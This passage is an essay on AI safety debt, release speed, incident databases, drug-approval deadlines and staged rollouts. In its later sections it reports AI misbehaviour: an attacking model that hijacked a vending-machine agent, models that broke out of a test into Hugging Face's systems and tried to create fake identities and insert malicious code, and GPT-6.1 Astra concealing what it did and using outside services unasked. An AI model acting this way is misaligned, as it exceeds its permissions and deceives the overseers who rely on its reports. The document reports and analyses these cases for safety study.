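A repair can also become harder because the people responsible stop thinking it is necessary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. The design did not allow for damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints, but engineers found such damage after several early flights, analysed it and concluded that the amount was tolerable. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the staff were largely following NASA's procedures and did not think they were gambling.

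The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a disaster, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Even if each flight had a one-in-25 chance of disaster, a run of 24 flights would avoid one about 38% of the time.

Marais and Leveson model several ways in which organisations gradually become less safe. In one, which they call complacency, close oversight reduces accidents until people see it as an unnecessary expense and cut it. Accidents stay low for a while because of training and habits from the stricter period. By the time accidents return, few people connect them with the cuts. NASA declared the space shuttle operational after its test flights, and several NASA safety groups lost staff or functions because managers expected routine flights to need less checking.

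In another pattern they describe, a quick remedy removes the symptom, and with it the pressure to look for the cause. Patches that restrain a badly trained model resemble this. They also describe an "eternally receding deadline", and a debt card has one if the company keeps moving its date. They suggest tying goals to standards or deadlines that outsiders enforce, so that any slippage is more visible.

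Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, attributes the drift to organisations measuring performance over short periods, when safety can be judged only over long ones. A startup that reports its growth weekly and has a serious accident once every five years gets about 260 growth figures for each accident.

The same effect would work against an engineer who wants 15 days to add an approval step to an agent. The step takes no more time to add than it did at launch, but after a year without a serious loss, the engineer has to persuade managers that it is still needed. Suppose the managers began the year thinking it equally likely that the monthly chance of a serious loss was 2% or 0.2%. The probability of a year without a loss is 78% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower one. Such a year should therefore raise their confidence in the lower rate from 50% to only about 55%, but in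 practice they may treat it as proof that the risk is low.

Growth exposes faults that occur at random, because millions of users will soon run into them, but it also attracts attackers. A small product may escape attack for a year simply because it isn't yet worth attacking, so its record is a poor guide to the year after it becomes popular. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in late 2025 that AI companies were normalising prompt injection by taking the absence of successful attacks as a sign of security.

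These theories are limited as evidence because they come largely from studying organisations after disasters, and organisations that drifted without an accident rarely attract an inquiry. Marais judged the normalisation of deviance useful but significantly limited as a basis for assessing risk. It can explain why a cheap repair remains undone, but it doesn't measure how quickly the reluctance to do it grows.

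### When waiting makes the repair cheaper

Postponed safety work can get easier, and prompt injection is the clearest example. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training a model to attack the company's other models and using those attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct attacks, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the company's best released model from four months earlier, with no loss of general ability. One family of attacks had worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now worked less than 10% of the time.

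A startup whose agent runs on such a model could get much of that protection by switching to the new version. Spending those four months writing its own filters might have left it with a worse result and more code to maintain. Tools for finding flaws in code have also improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a product the company sells to businesses that scans their programs for weaknesses and suggests patches for a person to review. A founder with an old, insecure application may find it cheaper to repair now than when a model first wrote it. OpenAI's delay in retiring GPT-4o had a similar effect, because the second retirement affected far fewer regular users than an immediate one would have.

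The improvement took work as well as time. OpenAI used as much computing power on its attacking model as on some of its largest runs of this later stage of training. If every company had postponed the work, there would have been no better model to switch to. Progress also isn't guaranteed. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

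Attackers can use better tools too. OpenAI's attacking model succeeded in 84% of scenarios in one set of tests, compared with 13% for human testers. It also took control of the agent running a vending machine in the company's office, changed prices and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI keeps the model to itself, but an outsider may build something similar. A startup that waits for better defences may therefore face stronger attacks before those defences are available.

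Even when a repair gets cheaper, waiting is worthwhile only if the saving exceeds the exposure in the meantime. The gap in the earlier example costs $40,000 to repair and has an exposure of $10,000 a month, or about $108,000 over a year. If a new tool will halve the repair cost in a year, waiting for it saves only $20,000. Counting the costs to everyone, the delay is worthwhile only if the tool arrives within about two months or the company contains the gap until then.

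## Whether faster release leads to more harm

Haste came before Uber's fatal crash and several of the chatbot failures, but a list of failures can't show that haste makes harm more likely. Suppose that eight of ten notorious failures followed a hurried release. If companies hurry 80% of all their releases, hurried releases fail no more often than others. If they hurry only 40%, a hurried release is six times as likely to fail as an unhurried one. To find out whether haste raises the risk, researchers would also have to count the releases that went well, which companies don't write post-mortems about.

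### How incidents get into the databases

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People submit published reports, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough to count. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's HAI institute, uses the database as its main source for incidents because the records are reliable. The database had 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. Checking reports by hand takes time, and the collection leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases.

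The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of this work, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem unrelated to harm from AI. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The models then classify each article individually, and the majority can change the group's label. For example, an "incident" becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a danger. Another model writes a summary, fills in details such as the type of harm and the country, and checks whether the event matches one already on file.

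The OECD monitor's method produces much larger numbers. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure so far, and an average of 326 a month over six months. The AI Incident Database's editors record about as many incidents in a year as the monitor finds in a month.

A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies), is broader because it covers public disputes about a system as well as harm from it. A company can appear there because people objected to a product that injured nobody.

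Published analyses of these collections mostly sort cases by subject. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the 148 cases added to the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27 cases), influence operations (25), errors in court filings and other formal records (19), and accidents and other problems with robots and vehicles (18). Another 11 cases involved chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or similar dangers. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides news reports into 14 themes and tracks changes in each theme's share of coverage.

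Classifying an incident by subject does not show whether a rushed release caused it. An editor can record that a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice without knowing whether its maker had spent a day or six months testing for that. The AI Incident Database separately classifies likely technical failures, but a technical failure can result from haste, an honest mistake or a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

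### Why the counts can't rank companies

The totals depend heavily on where editors and journalists look. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, yet it accounts for at least 15 of the 148 cases in Atherton's roundup. Reports of fake videos around an election there prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurred in a country or at a company.

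Some cases are also added years after they happened. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake warning that failed in 2023. Going by the case numbers, which stood at 1153 at the start of Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025, editors added 466 cases in the year to July 2026. That count reflects the editors' work as much as the harm that occurred during the year.

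Automated counting introduces its own errors. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days, and says that later ones are likely to become a separate event. A death that returns to the news with a lawsuit, a trial and a verdict could therefore count several times. The same document also gives two different averages for the number of incidents and hazards the monitor records each day, around 10 and 30.

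The most serious omission is the number of users. Suppose a large chatbot company has 40 reported incidents and 400 million users, and a small one has 10 incidents and 20 million users. The large company has four times as many incidents but only a fifth as many per user.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 10 |
| Users | 400 million | 20 million |
| Reported incidents per million users | 0.1 | 0.5 |
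| True rate, if the press reports half of the large company's incidents and a tenth of the small one's | 0.2 | 5 |
| True rate, if the press reports a tenth of the large company's incidents and half of the small one's | 1 | 1 |

Depending on what the press covers, the small company is either 25 times as dangerous per user as the large one or equally dangerous. Users may also be the wrong unit. If the small company's users each have ten times as many conversations, its reported rate per conversation is half the large company's. The count also ignores severity, so a misquoted book and a death each count as one case.

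Ranking companies by their number of cases in the roundup would be misleading. At least six cases involve Waymo and two involve Zoox, a rival robotaxi company that has driven far less. One of the Waymo cases is a car that caught fire after driving over a firework. ChatGPT appears in at least eight of the 11 chatbot cases, but it is the most widely used chatbot and would be expected to appear often even if it were no more dangerous than the others. The roundup also can't be used to compare hurried companies with careful ones, because incident records seldom include how long the company tested the product.

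### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Medicine has better records, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows when each review began and ended and tracks what happens to patients afterwards. Since a 1992 law, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for prompt decisions, and the agency promises to decide 90% of applications within a set period, usually ten months.

In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues compared drugs that the FDA had approved just before its deadline with other drugs. They reported that 14% of the first group later had severe safety problems, meaning a withdrawal or the strongest kind of warning, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter conceded that the team had left out "four or five" of the strongest warnings, but said the FDA's records also had gaps. The corrected figures for 1993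 to 2005 are 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

Those percentages come to about 13 and 11 drugs. With numbers this small, a few missing warnings matter, and the correction cut the difference from almost fivefold to threefold. Chance alone would still produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, but the two groups of drugs may have differed in other ways.

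*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covered a longer period and found that approvals pile up just before deadlines. Drugs approved at those times again had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested this was because a looming deadline cuts short the last stage of discussion, when officials settle the warnings on a drug's label. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed the finding, arguing that the study still contained errors and omitted obvious differences between drugs, and that with clean data the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both the agency's critics and its defenders had a stake in the dispute.

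Later work mostly supports Carpenter. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports on research into 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% of them had a safety problem after approval, and the rate was higher among drugs approved near a deadline. But Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings*, found that most of the easily measured information available during a review didn't predict later problems. If so, reviewing the same information for longer might not have helped.

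Approval dates offer the best answer to the objection that the drugs being compared differ, since a December decision date does not itself make a drug more dangerous. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays, when officials seemed to be finishing pending work. The drugs approved in these surges had more reported hospitalisations and deaths, although they were no more novel than the rest. By a rough calculation, the surges led to 1,400 to 9,000 additional deaths a year.

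This study has the same weakness as the AI databases, in that popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them. Cohen and colleagues ran additional tests on American data that adjusted for how many people took each drug. The study also lacked data on benefits. If regulators are usually too cautious, a hurried approval may help more patients than it harms.

These results mostly measure the effect of deadline pressure rather than speed, since a drug that the FDA approves in the last week of a ten-month review has had a longer review than one it approves after six months. Evidence on speed itself is mixed. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* found more warnings and withdrawals after the 1992 law but could not establish the cause, while *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference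 in the rate of warnings. Among AI companies, the closest parallel to a deadline approval is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in the week before a launch date that its leaders had already chosen. If the drug results carry over, fixing the date in advance may have been a bigger mistake than planning a short test.

### Faster software releases

Software companies have changed their pace more abruptly than drug regulators. In March 2011 Mozilla went from releasing a major version of its Firefox browser about every 52 weeks to releasing one every six weeks, partly because it was losing users to Google's Chrome. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) compared crash reports and bug records from before and after the switch.

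After adjusting for the time between versions, the researchers found almost no difference in the number of post-release bugs before and after the switch to faster releases. Developers fixed bugs faster after the switch, but they fixed a smaller proportion and postponed the harder ones to later versions. The browser also crashed sooner after a user started it. The postponed bugs look like the beginning of a debt, but the crash data end only nine months after the switch, which is too early to show whether the bugs took more work to fix later.

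Mozilla released a new version every six weeks, but each one spent at least 18 weeks in test channels before it reached most users, so the word "rapid" exaggerates what the company did. It shortened the interval between releases much more than the time for testing each one. More developers also worked on each version after the switch to six-week releases, so the schedule may not explain every difference.

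DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams for about a decade. It measures speed by how often a team releases and how long a change takes to reach users, and stability by how often releases fail and how soon the team recovers. Teams that do well on speed have generally done well on stability too. Small releases may explain this, because it's easier to find a fault in one change than in 500 released together. But the answers are self-reported, and a capable team might be both fast and reliable without either causing the other.

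In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with an estimated 7.2% drop in release stability and a 1.5% drop in delivery speed. In the 2025 survey, teams that used more AI delivered faster but still had less stable releases.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. It analysed 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer reached about twice its earlier level ten months after the request. Comparisons of the same developers before and after they began using AI suggest that AI raised output by at least about half. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

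The number of reversals can rise even as their share of all changes falls. By the end of the study, AI use was associated with 1.8 times as many changes per developer and 1.4 times as many reversals. If a group of developers had previously made 1,000 changes, 20 of them reversals, they would now make 1,800, 28 of them reversals. The share would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, but users would encounter 40% more mistakes that had to be undone. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than output, but it is unclear from the records whether the bugs were old or new.

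The company kept up by having people check less. The share of changes that human reviewers looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in public code for AI research. Compared with the rate in early 2024, human reviewers by June 2026 left 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on changes written with AI and 54% fewer on other changes.

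He and colleagues saw no sudden drop in quality, but they caution that counting reversals misses many defects and all incidents. The result is also close to a best case, because the company they chose paid for as much AI as its engineers wanted. The decline in human review might be harmless if the automated reviewers are good, but it might equally be a safety debt that hasn't yet shown up in the figures, like the space shuttle programme's cuts to oversight during years without an accident.

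### Stable software can still harm people

None of the software studies measured injuries. Crashes and reversed changes are signs that a program failed to do what its engineers intended, but some of the worst AI products did what they were built to do. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, so the update would count as one reversal in these statistics. Character.AI let teenagers have open-ended conversations with its characters for more than three years. If the company never reversed a change in that time, its product would appear more stable by the same measures.

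A team that releases often may break its program every week, repair it within the hour and harm nobody. The software studies therefore answer one objection to speed, that a faster schedule must produce buggier programs. They support Hoffman and Yeh's view that a company can be quick without being reckless, as long as someone has built the tests and channels that make this possible, but they don't show that a faster launch is safe for a user who is thinking about suicide.

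The drug studies measure harm to people, but a drug has a fixed formula and a known dose, while a chatbot's maker can change it overnight and people may use it for very different things. Together, the two kinds of study cover speed and harm, but no study covers both for the same AI product.

### Scale, misuse and unsolved science

A sceptic could attribute most AI incidents to wider use rather than hasty release. Far more people use AI than a few years ago, so incidents could have multiplied even as products became safer. If the number of users triples and the incident rate per user halves, total incidents still rise by 50%. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. In surveys by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, although the AI Incident Database's count rose by more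 than half in 2025. Among organisations reporting incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

Many of the other cases involve misuse. Scams, influence operations and sexual images make up 64 of the 148 cases in Atherton's roundup, or 43%, and in nearly all of them someone set out to deceive or humiliate others. Scammers sent one Florida family AI-generated pictures of its missing dog to get money, supposedly for a vet. Another three months of testing would have done little to prevent this, because a picture of a dog is an ordinary request.

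Other incidents come from problems that no company has solved. Lawyers have filed quotations or citations invented by ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Thomson Reuters' legal research tool, Westlaw CoCounsel. These companies work in very different ways, but their products made the same error. Anthropic and Waymo both have a reputation for caution, yet Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones on motorways in two states and drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. The sceptic argues that haste can't be the main cause if careful developers have incidents too.

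Incidents at Waymo show that caution doesn't eliminate risk, but they don't rule out that faster release causes more harm. Non-smokers get lung cancer too, but smoking still causes it, as we know from comparing how often each group gets the disease. Similarly, finding out whether caution reduces risk would require incident rates for comparable companies. Some misuse was also easy to foresee and block, such as the use of Grok to undress people in photographs.

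Defenders of growth-first doctrine cannot easily blame harm on scale, because the doctrine aims for rapid growth. Even where haste did not create a defect, the decision to grow before fixing it exposed more people to it.

The yearly incident totals can't show whether faster release leads to more harm. The rise from 233 incidents to 362 reflects more users, more scammers, more reporters and perhaps more rushed releases, and the databases don't contain enough information to separate these effects.

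### The study that would decide it

A study could test whether faster release leads to more harm by comparing releases, including those with no reported harm. For each release, researchers would need the dates when the company finished building the product and launched it, the hours testers spent on safety in between, the number of users, and how much they used the product. Reviewers who didn't know how long the company had tested would then read reports of harm and judge how serious each harm was and whether the product had contributed.

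A sensible company tests its most dangerous products longest, so comparable releases are difficult to find, and a simple comparison could make testing look harmful. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by using calendar dates. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a rival's launch, which can shorten a company's testing for reasons unrelated to the product's dangers. Comparing teams inside one company would also help. The bank ING, for example, had 611 teams releasing at different speeds when van Deursen, Gousios and colleagues studied it. Best of all, a company could take updates that had passed its normal tests and randomly choose half for another month of testing.

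The study would also have to be large. Suppose serious harm followed 5% of unhurried releases and 15% of hurried ones, as with the drugs. Researchers would need about 140 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that pace one company would take 56 years to supply 280 releases. Researchers would need to include many companies or study milder, more common harms.

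Time is another obstacle. Researchers could follow drugs for more than a decade because the drugs stayed on sale, but GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for less than two years. To detect something like emotional dependence, researchers would have to keep following users after the model was removed.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether faster release leads to more harm from AI products. Companies keep dated records of their releases and tests, so the main obstacle is getting access to them. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, analysed 312,502 recorded runs of Firefox's tests, but no AI company has made comparable records of its safety tests public. Disclosure has been getting worse. The average score on an index of how open the makers of large models are fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI lists the effects of products after release among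 the largest gaps.

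## Whether staged rollout can contain the risk

In a staged rollout, a company releases a new version to a small group first and widens access only if the version passes set checks. The company still launches early, but a defect reaches thousands of people instead of millions. Staging can therefore limit the damage from a bad release even if the company doesn't know how much haste adds to the risk. If staging keeps most of the speed and prevents most of the harm, advocates of growing first and their critics have much less to disagree about.

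### From the first users to the last

Suppose a company wants to let its office agent send email. Its own staff use the feature first, a practice called dogfooding. Employees notice faults and know whom to tell, and a mistaken message to a colleague usually does little harm. But they also avoid the tasks they know the agent does badly, and customers won't know to do that.

The next stage is a canary release, in which the company gives the feature to perhaps 1% of its customers, picked at random, and leaves the rest on the old version. It can then compare the two groups over the same days, so an unusually busy day doesn't distort the result.

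Engineers also put the feature behind a switch, a setting that turns it off for everyone without a new release. Google did something similar in February 2024, when it stopped Gemini from generating images of people but left the rest of the chatbot running. Engineers can switch off a part they can separate from the rest of the product, such as an agent's access to email, but not a behavior the model has learned.

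If the first group has no trouble, the company widens access in steps, for example to 10%, then 50%, then everyone, and waits at each step for problems to appear. Meanwhile, a program monitors signs of failure and automatically restores the old version if they pass a limit. This takes minutes at 3 a.m., when a person might take two hours.

A small first group exposes fewer people to a faulty feature, but it makes the complaint limit hard to set because only large changes show up clearly. Suppose 10,000 people have the new feature and one customer in 1,000 normally complains each week, so the company expects about ten complaints. If 20 complaints trigger a rollback, chance alone will cause one in only about one week in 300. But if the feature doubles the rate of complaints, the company will catch it in a given week only slightly more than half the time. With 100,000 people, the company would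 expect 100 complaints from a sound feature and 200 from the faulty one, so a limit of 150 would almost never roll back the sound feature or miss the faulty one.

Error budgets, which Google's engineers popularised, govern the pace of later releases. A team decides in advance how often its service may fail. If it allows 0.1% of requests to fail and handles 10 million a month, it has a budget of 10,000 failures. The team can release features as fast as it likes until the budget runs out. It then stops adding features and works on reliability until failures fall below the limit. This suits a company in a hurry, because nobody has to argue for caution before each launch.

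A safety budget should be set as a number of people harmed rather than as a failure rate, because a fixed rate lets the harm grow with the product. At 100 million requests a month, a failure rate of 0.1% is 100,000 failures. A budget set as a number of people harmed would run out ten times as fast if use grew tenfold. For deaths, the only sensible budget is zero, so one credible case halts new features until somebody has explained it.

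### An update that skipped the stages

The security company CrowdStrike already had a staged rollout in July 2024, but did not use it for the update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers (Cybersecurity Dive). Its Falcon product puts a program called a sensor on each customer's computer. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out small files that told the sensor which new attacks to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these files went straight to customers after an automatic check, because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats.

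One of these files, released at 04:09 UTC on July 19, made the sensor try to read a 21st input when the program supplied only 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the mismatch to a sensor version from February. Earlier tests had missed it, and four earlier releases of the same type had worked, because they all accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The success of those four releases was no evidence that a file requiring the 21st input would work.

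CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million computers had crashed. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file. Many that had received it kept crashing before they could download the correction, so someone had to repair them by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the withdrawal.

A very small first group would have been enough to reveal the fault, which crashed computers almost at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 computers and waited 15 minutes, it would have crashed no more than those 1,000, a reduction of about 99.99%. Everyone else would have waited 15 more minutes for protection against whatever attack the file described. Each file must now pass a canary test before CrowdStrike releases it to successively wider groups, waiting after each step and rolling the file back if problems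 appear.

For AI companies, the equivalent of CrowdStrike's small files is the instructions given to a model. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came from a change to its instructions, not from a new model. A company that releases its models in careful stages but lets staff rewrite the instructions for all users at once has left the same gap CrowdStrike did.

CrowdStrike's failure was also unusually easy to catch because it was immediate, frequent and obvious. Dangerous advice about medicines that a chatbot gives to one user in 100,000 would be much harder to catch.

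### What a clean trial rules out

If a product harms each user with probability *p*, the chance that a trial of *n* users harms nobody is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate of harm that a trial with no harmed users can't rule out at 95% confidence. For rare harms, this rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a trial of 10,000 users harms nobody, the true rate could therefore still be nearly 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 cases among 10 million users. It could also be much lower, or even zero, but the trial can't show that.

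A company can use the same formula to calculate how many users it needs for a given chance of seeing a harm at least once. If the harm affects one user in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 users for a 95% chance.

| Users in a trial that harms nobody | Highest rate it allows (95% bound) | Cases at that rate among 10 million users | Chance that a trial this size reveals a 1-in-100,000 harm |
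|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 | Over 99.9% |

The trial of 300,000 would harm three people on average. Three double-booked hotel rooms may be acceptable, but no company could defend three suicides. For rare and grave harms, testers have to try to provoke the failure before anyone outside the company uses the product. The table's figures also hold only if the company hears of every case. If only one harmed user in ten reports the harm, the company needs 3 million users to have the same chance of learning about it.

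The rule of three also helps in interpreting tests with no failures. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that run continuously and handle email, shopping and other errands. Before launch, OpenAI tested them in 100 separate runs of 500 simulated emails each, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In each run, 166 emails tried to hijack the agent, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If every attack were independent, the success rate could still be as high as 1 in 5,500. But a single program wrote all the attacks, so they may share the same blind spots. A more cautious approach is to count each run as one trial, which allows a failure rate of up to 3% per run. In another test, OpenAI changed the agent's permissions partway through a task, and the agent responded correctly in all 17 cases. An agent with a true failure rate of 16% would achieve that result about one time in 20.

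OpenAI doesn't claim more than this. Six days after publishing that document, it added a note that seeing no failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Harm that is slower than the rollout

A larger trial doesn't help if the harm takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. A two-week trial of a million people would miss emotional dependence, which can take months to develop.

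Meta's personal agent, Muse, shows how quickly a product can reach millions of people before a delayed harm appears. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21, 2026, that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported. At that average rate of about 220,000 a day, Muse would have had 300,000 users, enough to reveal an immediate 1-in-100,000 harm, in less than a day and a half. But a harm that takes three months to appear would not yet have shown up in even the first users when all 10 million had joined. We can't tell from the account figure what checks Meta made along the way.

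A staged rollout that starts with 10,000 users and grows tenfold every two weeks reaches 10 million in six weeks. If a defect causes harm within days, the company can stop at the first step, before 99.9% of those people have the product. For harms like this, the dispute over growing first largely disappears, because the company gives up very little speed. But this schedule offers no protection against a harm that takes three months to appear, because the first group would show it about seven weeks after the rollout reaches 10 million.

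The company could wait three months at the first step, but it would give up the speed that growth-first doctrine values. To lose less speed, it could instead keep a random group on the old version for several months after moving everyone else to the new one, and compare the two groups. This would let the company discover the harm sooner than it would from lawsuits, though it wouldn't prevent it.

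Testers can also try to simulate long periods of use. OpenAI gave the model behind Dots a simulated clock and up to a year to finish its tasks, and found that it ignored warnings no more often than with a limit of four minutes. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model may have been doing less. In another test, OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten. The share of runs in which the agent moderately exceeded its instructions, for example by carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, and the rate may level off, but someone who keeps an agent for a year will give it far more than a dozen tasks.

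### What the gates have caught

OpenAI's first staged release was GPT-2, in 2019. That February it published a version about a twelfth of the size of the full model, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI itself decided when to release each version. It consulted university researchers and watched for misuse such as automated propaganda, and in November it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay cost OpenAI little money because it wasn't selling the model. The delay also gave less protection than planned, because two recent graduates of Brown University had released their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

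Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos, its most capable model for finding and exploiting security flaws, before releasing a safer version in June 2026. An Anthropic executive said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic chose to give up sales to everyone it kept waiting, though the amount is hard to estimate.

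Restricting which customers can use a model can't contain harm it does to outsiders during testing, before it has any customers. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its cybersecurity tests, most of them by a model called Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project.

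OpenAI had already learned this in July, when its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models involved was unreleased and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI responded by extending its rollout controls to its own staff and training. Its next model, Astra, was not involved in the break-in, but on August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

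Astra then had to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it, and only some staff had access at first. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until August 28. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI released Astra on September 3 to organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, and promised it to paying customers and developers "in the coming days". A small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first.

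OpenAI reported that, in testing, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also concluded that the model could threaten real systems but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so OpenAI acted on the more alarming evidence. OpenAI accepted other faults that remained in testing. In deliberately difficult office tasks, Astra caused an unintended outcome 3% of the time even with its rules for asking permission, compared with 8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tried to work around a warning in 19% of test runs, down from 64%.

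OpenAI released Astra nearly four weeks after announcing its abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The staged launch also annoyed customers. The design company ZURB reports that Altman apologised for a "messy rollout" and gave waiting subscribers no firm date. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its place in the market. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) relays the company's statement that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Hoffman and Yeh's argument implies that a delay can be fatal. This month-long delay was not, but OpenAI was already one of the largest companies in its market.

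OpenAI's monitoring also shows how quickly a large company can now respond. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Responding within an hour is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes a day, but too slow to prevent a file from being deleted. OpenAI added checks that automatically stop suspicious actions when customers use Astra.

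### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a gate stopping a faulty model before any customer used it. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found that it followed instructions too loosely and concealed what it had or hadn't done. It also used outside services without asking, in ways that went beyond its task (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A canary release might have missed some of this, because users rarely complain about actions the agent has hidden from them.

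OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the developer conference where it could have announced the model. The timing was embarrassing, but the decision was probably less costly than it looked, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it. A start-up with a single product and three months of money left would find the same decision much harder. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution, including an inquiry into AI risks that the Federal Trade Commission opened at about that time (Patel, 2026, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*).

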